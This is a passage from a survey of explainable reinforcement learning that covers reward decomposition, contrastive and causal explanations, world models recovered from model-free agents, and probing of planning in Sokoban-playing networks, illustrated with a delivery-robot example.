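For the robot, d = 0.9. Falling alone contributes 2, which is more than 0.9, so MSX⁺ contains only falling. Removing falling leaves MSX⁺ empty, so v = 0 and MSX⁻ contains only delivery. The explanation is "fewer falls, despite the delay", which is no shorter than the full table because the robot has only two kinds of reward.

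Suppose instead that the designer also penalises crowding people, noise, battery use and wear on the wheels, and that the differences in favour of the long corridor are as follows.

| Falling | Crowding | Noise | Battery | Delivery | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

Now d = 2.2. Falling alone is no longer enough, but falling and crowding together come to 2.6, so they form MSX⁺. Without crowding, the total is v = 2. The disadvantages in battery use and delivery add up to 2.1, which is more than 2, so they form MSX⁻. The explanation leaves out noise and wear, but someone can still check from the four remaining numbers that crowding was needed to justify the choice.

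This method relies on the total being the sum of the parts. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) extend it to agents whose values combine predictions in more complicated ways. They object to explaining an agent with predictions it learned on the side, since it may not use them when it chooses, so they build the predictions into the agent. One network predicts quantities that people understand, such as future energy use, and a second network calculates the Q-value from those predictions alone.

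To find how much each prediction contributes to a preference, Lin and colleagues move gradually from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one and average the second network's sensitivity to each prediction along the way. These contributions add up to the difference in Q-values, so a minimal sufficient explanation is again possible. Somebody has to choose the predicted quantities by hand, but they argue that this is worth the effort in many applications and that suitable quantities often exist already.

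### When the rewards arrive

Delivery is certain in the long corridor, but the belief map shows 0.81, only because the reward arrives two steps late. The figure looks like an 81% chance of delivery because belief maps, like reward components, mix likelihood with delay.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the value by time instead. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95, the values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split by step, they are:

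- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Without discounting, both routes would be worth 4. The drone flies down only because the coins come sooner that way, which nobody could work out from the values 3.26 and 3.52.

The method changes the network so that for each action it outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one figure for all later reward. These outputs add up to the Q-value. Towers and colleagues also note that the outputs cannot be recovered from the Q-value, since different outputs can have the same sum. During training, the first output moves towards the reward the agent has just received, and each later output moves towards the network's discounted prediction from one step later.

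This works on a larger scale than anyone has shown for belief maps. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games, and the new versions scored about as well as the originals (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example). Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor. In Space Invaders, the predictions showed that the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. However, the explanation applies to the retrained agent, whose Q-values are close to the original's but not identical, so a developer who has to account for what the original did can examine only a near copy.

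Splitting the value by time alone does not distinguish the robot's two buildings, because in both the short corridor is worth 7 at the first step and nothing afterwards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) solves this by predicting the probability of each kind of event at each future step. If each event has a fixed reward, these probabilities are enough to break the value down by kind of reward, by time, or both. The table shows what each method would give for the robot.

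| Method | Long corridor | Short corridor, bad floor | Short corridor, low pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value only | 8.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Belief map | 0.81 deliveries | 0.9 deliveries, 0.1 falls | 1 delivery |
| Split by reward | Delivery 8.1 | Delivery 9, falling −2 | Delivery 7 |
| Split by step | 0, 0, 8.1 | 7, 0, 0 | 7, 0, 0 |
| Events by step | Certain delivery at step 3 | At step 1, delivery (0.9) or fall (0.1) | Certain delivery at step 1 |

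Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi collecting its passenger after four or five steps and finishing after nine or ten. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first and not collecting the passenger until step 18 or later. The predictions revealed a fuel threshold that the policy had learned without anyone programming it.

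They trained the policy first, then trained the predictors from experience, without a simulator. The theorem of Yau and colleagues does not rule out this kind of post hoc method, which collects new information instead of trying to extract it from the values. Like a simulation, however, the method describes what the finished policy will do, and it would not have uncovered the false assumption behind the estimate of −7.5.

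Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations "reliable and trustworthy", and the mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event. But the largest error in a predicted probability was between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event, for actions the policy chose, and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. Explaining why the policy chose one action rather than another requires predictions for the rejected action too, so a developer should check those before relying on the explanation.

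### Rewards that come in one piece

Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the states expected to follow it and 10 that use expected rewards, mainly through reward decomposition. The second approach depends on a reward whose parts mean something to people. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* that most robot tasks have a reward that only records success or failure, which leaves nothing to decompose.

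Suppose the delivery robot's designer had used such a reward, with 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. The short corridor would be worth 0.9 and the long one 0.81, so the robot would take the short one. The Q-value would have only one component, and falls would appear in it only as missing deliveries. A belief map could still count the falls, since it records events whether or not they affect the reward.

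Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by designing a reward with parts. They trained a robot arm to pick up objects of a certain shape in a certain order of colour, with separate rewards for shape and colour. In one scene the arm chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, while the red one scored 0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape, so colour decided the choice. This explanation is clear, but it is possible only because the designers planned for it before training. Adding parts to the reward of an existing task can also change which policy is best, so the agent that is easier to explain may behave differently.

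Sometimes the reward already has parts, but the agent learned only their total. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the program that calculates the reward so that it returns each part separately. It then runs a simulator to split an action's value by part and by time. This avoids retraining the agent but requires a simulator that matches the real system.

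Even when the reward is split correctly, its components do not show which parts of the state affect them, as Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. If the robot steers by camera, a component of −2 for falling might depend on the damaged floor or on a warning sign beside it. The component would be the same in either case until somebody moved the sign. Lu and colleagues try to identify the relevant parts of the state by training a filter for each kind of reward, which keeps only what is needed to predict that reward.

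## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

Most methods in the previous section keep extra records while the agent trains. Someone who has only the finished agent can instead build a separate model of the world, without changing the agent. The model predicts what the agent's action will lead to and what a different action would have led to, and the difference between the two predictions is the explanation.

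### Turning "why not?" into a second policy

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) proposed an early method of this kind in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. It has four steps:

1. **Translate.** Classifiers turn the agent's states into concepts that users know, such as "next to a wall", and turn the results of actions into outcomes such as "in a trap".
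2. **Build the alternative.** The method converts the behaviour the user asks about into a policy of its own, the foil policy.
3. **Simulate.** A transition model predicts n steps under the agent's policy and n steps under the foil policy. If no such model exists, a separate program can learn one from the agent's experience.
4. **Compare.** The explanation reports outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other.

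In their example, a user asks why an agent on a grid goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. To build the foil policy, the method adds a bonus Q_I to the learned values Q_t:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The bonus should be just large enough for the user's action to beat the learned one. It is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state in question and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while, then returns to the agent's normal behaviour.

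The published formula doesn't always achieve this. It makes the bonus proportional to the immediate reward for the user's action minus the immediate reward for the learned action. If the user's action has a lower immediate reward, the bonus is negative and pushes the foil policy away from the action the user asked about. Basing the bonus on the difference between the learned values would avoid the problem.

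For the delivery robot, that gap is 1.1, so a bonus of 1.2 is enough to make the foil policy take the short corridor. When outcomes are uncertain, van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating only the most probable path. In the short corridor, that path ends in a delivery after one step, so the simulation leaves out the fall and the robot's choice looks like a mistake. Their other option, which keeps every possible path with its probability, works better here.

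The comparison must also include the outcomes unique to each policy, because falls happen only under the foil policy and would be missing from a list of outcomes unique to the robot's own policy. With these settings, the explanation is that the long corridor always leads to a delivery after three steps, while the short one leads to a delivery after one step but ends in a fall one time in ten.

In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. They picked the one they found more helpful for understanding the agent, and afterwards said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action, and they preferred ample information. The preference for more information is at odds with the method's use of contrasts to keep explanations short.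 Van der Waa and colleagues also note that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explanations of it may have seemed trivial. The study didn't test whether the explanations improved people's understanding of the agent.

A contrast only helps if it involves the alternative the user had in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, therefore recommends letting users name the alternative. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim and colleagues let users name a different action at one moment, a different style of behaviour or a different controller, such as a simple on-off switch.

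### Causal graphs of actions and rewards

A simulation shows what happens but not which events cause which. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds this information with an *action influence model*, a causal graph in which each arrow between two variables is labeled with an action.

The main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which, along with the number of barracks, affects how many allied units the agent gets by training marines. The number of allied units affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, and it is rewarded for destroying them.

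A person draws the graph, and a program learns the strength of each effect. For every variable and every action that influences it, the program fits an equation to the agent's stored transitions. For example, one equation predicts the number of depots after the agent builds a depot, given the number of workers.

The method answers "why did it build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from that action to the reward. Long chains would overwhelm people, so it keeps only the first effect, the variables just before the reward, and the reward. The answer is roughly that the agent built it to have more depots, so that it can have more units and destroy more of the enemy.

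To answer "why not build barracks?", the method uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would have been the right choice, then compares them with the actual state. In the published example, the agent has one supply depot, but the estimated conditions include three. The answer is therefore that the agent needs more depots, and the stated goal is again to destroy the enemy.

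In a graph for the delivery robot, someone would draw an arrow from the short corridor to falls. The program could then learn from past trips how often falls happen. But the person would draw that arrow only because they already suspected that the floor causes falls, and that suspicion is most of the explanation.

Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people in four equal groups. After a training phase with or without explanations, participants watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

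| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| Causal, with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The gain is modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations made no significant difference to trust.

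### Adding the action that comes next

People often explain an agent's action by a later action it makes possible, as the 240 explanations from the StarCraft II study showed. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* adds this later action, called the distal action, to the causal graph. It uses two more programs, both trained on the agent's recorded behaviour.

The first is a recurrent neural network, which uses the sequence of the agent's recent states and actions to predict which action the current one enables. For example, training marines enables an attack. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it also appears in the causal chain for the current action.

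The second program is a decision tree that imitates the policy by testing a few conditions on the state, such as whether there are more than two barracks. To answer a "why" question, the method keeps only the variables the tree used that are also in the causal chain. To answer a "why not" question, it moves a value just past the tree's threshold and checks whether the predicted action changes. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. If the tree predicts building barracks when their number drops to 1.99, the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99.

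The researchers first tested how often each method predicted the agent's next action, using six tasks and six learning algorithms. For action influence models, they had to derive the prediction from the models' equations, by choosing the action with the largest predicted effect. The table shows the best result from three versions of those equations, and the result for a tree with only as many leaves as there are actions.

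| Task | Action influence model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree scored higher every time, though by less than one point in Lunar Lander. Removing the limit on its size added less than four points at best and lowered the score by eleven in StarCraft II, so a small tree was enough. These figures don't cover the recurrent network, which predicts a later action.

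The researchers then ran a study with 90 people and three scenarios built in StarCraft II. The agent attacked an enemy base in the first scenario, rescued a missing unit in the second, and worked with the participant to build a series of structures in the third. Participants saw all three scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each, and answered four questions per scenario.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
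|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Joint building | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations outperformed no explanation in all three scenarios (p ≤ 0.001). They significantly outperformed causal explanations only in joint building (p < 0.001), while the differences in the attack (p = 0.297) and rescue (p = 0.095) scenarios could be due to chance. Joint building was also the only scenario in which people chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. The largest gain is therefore evidence that distal explanations help people work with an agent, and only indirect evidence that they help people predict its actions.

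### Learning the graph from data

The researchers drew the causal graphs in both studies by hand and acknowledge that this may be infeasible for larger problems. Krajna and colleagues point out that the method can learn which actions enable which others only if the graph accurately represents the problem.

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph instead, though a person still has to choose its variables. They test whether each variable at the next step still depends on each current variable once all the other current variables are known, and draw an arrow where it does. To explain an action, they simulate the agent for several steps and trace the arrows from the action to the rewards.

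In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) apply a similar idea to trained model-free agents. They recorded 200 runs of each agent and estimated how a change in one variable affects another when the rest stay the same. They drew an arrow between two variables only if at least 97.5% of the estimates had the same sign. On four tasks, the resulting models predicted the agent's action with 86% to 91% accuracy. An ordinary decision tree was more accurate on CartPole (94.1% against 91.4%) but less accurate on the other three, including a small strategy game (80.3% against 86.0%).

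Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced strategy game players to predict what would happen next. All eight answers were correct when the players could see the causal graph for the current state. Without it, four of eight were correct, even though the players could look at earlier states and importance scores for each feature. With so few answers, this result is only preliminary.

Learning causes from an agent's ordinary runs requires the strong assumption that the data include everything that affects both the supposed cause and its effect. Suppose the delivery robot had used the short corridor only on dry days. Its records would understate the risk of a fall, and an analysis without weather data couldn't correct this.

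In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by experimenting. They add a small random change to every action of a trained agent and record the effect on its total reward. They use the results to learn a much simpler model, with one cause and one effect, that responds to these changes in roughly the same way as the full system. The cause is a weighted combination of states and actions over time, so a person can see which states and actions mattered and when.

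In one test, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright. The simple model showed that the agent did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A second agent often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the model showed what change in force would prevent this. For a simulated robot playing table tennis, the model showed that balls near the net or the outer edge of the table were harder to return, which matched the positions of 400 balls the robot had missed.

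This method explains why whole runs succeed or fail, not why the agent made a particular choice. It also relies on small changes to actions, which make sense for a force or a steering angle but not for a robot's choice between two corridors. For such choices, Kekić and colleagues suggest changing the policy's internal settings instead, but they haven't tested this.

### When the added model is wrong

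Errors accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a path of ten steps is completely right about 60% of the time and a path of twenty steps about 36%.

Davoodi and Komeili (2021) faced a version of this problem in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, when they explained a walking robot's risk of falling. They used a log of about 600,000 steps to map which states can follow which. Among the states the robot could reach within n steps, they then identified the features that separated the risky ones from the safe ones. In one case, the main warning signs were the angle and speed of a joint in the front leg. The method detected danger only just before a fall when n was too small, and the features it picked out were less reliable when n was too large.

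Even a one-step forecast can be wrong if the model has little data. Suppose someone estimates the risk in the short corridor from 20 trips. There is a 39% chance that those trips include at most one fall, which gives an estimated risk of 5% or less. The short corridor is the better choice whenever the risk is below 6.3%, so with that estimate the simulation would contradict the robot's decision. The robot's owner couldn't tell whether the robot or the added model was wrong.

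More consistent explanations are not necessarily more accurate. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a causal model alongside the policy and reports that its explanations vary 82% less between similar states than random explanations do. Random explanations are a very weak baseline, and a causal model that made the same error in similar states would also produce consistent explanations.

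Starting from a real event can reduce errors. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models that take a recorded run and predict how it would have differed if the agent had acted otherwise under the same chance events. These models were easier to learn than ordinary world models when the surroundings were harder to predict than the effects of the action. The researchers aimed to train better agents, but such predictions could also help answer an owner's question about a particular trip.

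### The world or the agent

As the example of the half-trained robot showed, even a perfect model of the world would not show how an agent made its choice. *Distal Explanations* concedes this about the equations in action influence models. Those equations describe the environment, so they can show only why an action would be a good idea. Davoodi and Komeili's map can explain the risks facing any agent in the same environment, so it contains no information about how a particular agent decides.

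The decision tree in distal explanations comes closer, because it imitates the policy. But the tree can predict the right action for the wrong reason, and in the walking task it predicted the wrong action about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are meant to match an agent's behaviour, not recover its internal reasoning.

Yu and colleagues train the agent on the same model that explains it, to make the explanations more faithful. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) also start with a model-based agent, and add a second model that runs backwards. Given the action a user wanted and its result, the backward model generates a picture of what the world should have looked like beforehand.

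They tested these pictures on 70 people who had to work out why an agent failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen. Participants identified the cause in 65% of cases with the pictures and 27% without them. But the method depends on training data, and Singh and colleagues warn that its pictures may be poor for situations very different from those the agent usually explored. The method also doesn't directly help explain a finished model-free agent, unless that agent has learned a model of its own.

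Many users may not need to know how the agent decides. A customer waiting for a parcel wants to know when it will arrive, and a person working next to a robot wants to know where it will go. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) design explanations for needs like these. They observe an agent from outside and estimate how likely it is to take each action in each state and what tends to follow. From these estimates, they calculate how likely the agent is to achieve a hypothesized goal. They accept that attributing intentions to the agent may not be strictly correct, but argue that it is useful in practice, and they measure how reliable the explanations are.

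This is a good reply as long as conditions stay the same. But an owner who hears that the robot avoids the short corridor because it might fall there may repair the floor and expect the robot to start using that corridor. A simulation with the repaired floor would support that expectation, yet a model-free robot that has stopped learning will keep taking the longer route.

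## Whether model-free agents hold a model of the world

"Model-free" describes how an agent learns, so a model-free agent may still end up with a model of the world. Q-learning does not train an agent to predict the next state, but a large network could learn to do so if that helped it earn rewards. An explanation could then report the agent's own forecasts instead of those from a model that someone else built.

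The delivery robot has no model of the world, because its table holds only four numbers and none of them predicts what will happen next. It is harder to tell whether a neural network contains such a model. Researchers have looked for evidence of one in how agents choose between goals, in the values they learn, and in the activity inside their networks.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

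Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof holds for any agent design and training method, so it covers model-free agents too.

It concerns *goal-conditioned* agents, which take a goal as an input along with the history so far. A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals. If a goal offers alternatives ("either do this or do that"), its depth is that of the longest alternative.

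The agent can fall short of the best possible agent, within a limit set by its *failure rate*, δ (delta). For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof works by questioning the agent. Suppose a version of the delivery robot accepts goals, and staff put it back at the junction after every trip. Someone who wants to know the risk in the short corridor offers it a choice:

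- Show a green light, then make 25 trips through the short corridor with at most k falls.
- Show a red light, then make 25 trips through the short corridor with more than k falls.

The light doesn't affect the trips and only shows which alternative the robot has picked, so the questioner can stop there. The robot can't change its risk of falling, so the best it can do is pick the more likely alternative. If the true risk is 0.1, the chances are as follows.

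| k | At most k falls | More than k falls | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 93% | Red |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | Red |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | Green |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | Green |

The robot switches from red to green at k = 2, the median number of falls. Dividing this by the 25 trips gives an estimated risk of 2/25 = 0.08. A robot that acted as if the risk were 0.3 would switch at k = 7, giving an estimate of 7/25 = 0.28. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete set of transition probabilities, and the questioner needs only the agent's first action each time.

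### How accurate the recovered model is

An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late, so the estimate has an error. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the estimate lies between 0.39 and 0.61. A depth of 51 corresponds to 25 attempts, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening signal takes one.

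Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but if it maintains this for goals up to depth 501, the limit on the error is 0.1. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01 and the other numbers are as before, the limit is about 0.021, twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about an accident that happens once in a hundred trips, which may be the event its owner most wants explained.

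Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that depth is essential. Nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at immediate goals, which it must reach on its next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Their proof considers a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the agent's choices give no information about those probabilities.

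The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for the most trained agents and depths of 200 or more. For the least trained agents, even a depth of 600 only reduced the error to 0.155. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, but the procedure still worked on average.

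However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Because the procedure had no access to their models, the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model that exists, but not evidence that model-free training produces one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't fully observe the state. For random choices, δ must be below 0.5, because a robot that picked its light by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The error limit is also looser, rising from 0.105 to about 0.19 in the example above.

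The extension to partial observability holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. After showing its light, the agent can wander at random until it has completed its 25 attempts, perhaps without noticing that it has. It only has to judge correctly which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

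*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be competent everywhere in a world much larger than itself. An agent with narrower abilities needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for those abilities, and a model recovered from its behaviour may be wrong about the rest.

### One goal or many

These theorems don't cover an agent trained on a single fixed reward, like the original delivery robot. Its policy takes no goal as an input, so nobody can offer it alternatives. It makes one choice at the junction. If the robot has learned the right action, someone who knew the layout, the rewards and the discount factor could infer from that choice only that the risk of a fall is above about 6.3%.

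The learned values contain more information than the choice. If the short corridor can end only in a delivery worth 10 or a fall worth −20, and p is the probability of a fall, then the corridor's value is 10 − 30p, and a value of 7 implies p = 0.1. But if the corridor might instead lead to a side door where a delivery earns 7, the value no longer determines the risk, because it could also come from a certain delivery there.

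The two buildings could be distinguished if the robot also learned values for a second goal, with a reward of 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. The short corridor's value for this goal is 0.1 in the building with the bad floor and 0 in the building with the side door. This value, the original value, and the fact that probabilities add up to 1 are enough to work out all three probabilities.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a general method called P-learning. It reverses Q-learning by keeping the values fixed and adjusting a candidate world model until the Bellman equation holds.

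The number of goals this takes depends on the world. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough, unless that goal gives two possible next states the same reward and value. A maze that rewards only reaching the exit has this problem, because squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. In a finite world with chance, the guarantee generally requires at least as many goals as states.

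In practice, fewer goals often sufficed. Letcher and colleagues tested agents in a grid of four connected rooms and recovered the transitions almost perfectly from one goal when moves always worked, from four goals when random wind interfered, and from 20 when the agent was sometimes teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four positions. The model they extracted from it was accurate enough to train new policies to reach particular speeds, although the agent had been rewarded only for position. These agents were model-free, unlike those Richens and colleagues tested.

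The extracted model reflects the agent's mistakes, which makes it useful for explanation. For the half-trained robot's estimate of −7.5, solving 10 − 30p = −7.5 gives a risk of about 58%, which reveals the exaggerated danger much as the belief map did. The map's figure was lower, at 50%, because a quarter of the estimate still comes from the initial zero. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts consistently on a model of its own, their procedure similarly recovers that model even where it is wrong.

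None of this shows that an agent makes predictions when it acts. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The delivery robot still only compares 8.1 with 7. Finding out whether an agent uses forecasts requires looking inside it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

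The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory that carries over from one step to the next, and it runs through the layers three times before every move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

Earlier researchers had found that DRC agents solve more levels when they get extra time to compute before moving. This suggests planning, but a complicated set of learned habits might have the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed two concepts that the agent might use to plan, and looked for them in its memory:

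- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will next step onto a given square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never".

The board doesn't show either of these, because both depend on what the agent will do later. The researchers looked for them with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a weighted sum of the network's activations. A probe for one square has only 160 weights, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

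They scored the probes by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. An F1 score combines how often a probe is right when it predicts a class with the share of that class's cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for the four directions and "never", so a probe can't score well by answering "never" everywhere.

| What the probe sees | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
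| One square of the memory | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the memory | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The ranges cover the three layers. The one-square baseline is weak because a single square of the board gives little information about where anything will go. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the memory still does far better.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's memory. For example, adding a probe's weights for "left" to the numbers for a square pushes the network towards representing "left" there. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed one square towards the long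 route, then checked whether the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random change | Box's route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Similar changes helped the agent solve levels that it could otherwise solve only with extra time to compute. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes detected.

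The evidence about how the agent forms its plans is more qualitative. When the decoded concepts are drawn as arrows on the board, they form routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning technique, except that the network extends several routes at once. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that couldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one.

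### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network trained on Sokoban. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 store planned movements, which they call *path channels*. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Path channels can be read without a probe.

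To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Changing the channels for box movements redirected the agent's next action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they changed the memory using probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

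The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. **Start.** It activates path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extend.** Certain weights copy this activity one square further in the direction of movement, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other weights let a route turn.
3. **Prune.** Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can take its place.
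4. **Choose.** Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The weights in the second step encode where a push in each direction will take a box, which is part of a world model. Model-free training therefore produced some of what a model-based agent has. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers used their account of how it works to get it to solve a 40 × 40 level, by multiplying the extension weights by 1.4.

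In Taufeeque and colleagues' account, the numbers in the path channels don't reflect the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two ends meet first, and the researchers used this timing to make it take the longer one. The game deducts 0.1 from the reward for every step. This penalty may explain why training favoured short routes, but it doesn't describe how the trained network picks one.

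### Finding a plan in other agents

These methods depend on guessing the right concepts. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions, which seems just as natural a way to plan. Probes for those actions did only slightly better than the baseline, even with access to a layer's whole memory. Researchers who had tested only this could have concluded that the agent had no plan. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided probes but had to inspect the channels by hand, and couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96.

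Sokoban also makes the search unusually easy. The network's memory has a place for every square of the board, so researchers know where to look for a plan involving a given square. A robot that steers by camera has no such map, because the same patch of floor appears in a different part of the image whenever the robot turns. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four more training runs of the same design. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man, which also takes place on a grid. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

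If someone can decode a model-free agent's plan, they can use it to forecast what the agent will do, which explanations of these agents usually have to get from elsewhere. A user could see where the agent is going to push a box before it moves, and which routes it considered and dropped. The decoded plans contain errors, such as a missing arrow, and Bush and colleagues suspect that many of these are intermediate stages of the agent's planning. They could also be mistakes by the probe, and a user couldn't easily distinguish those from the agent's own.

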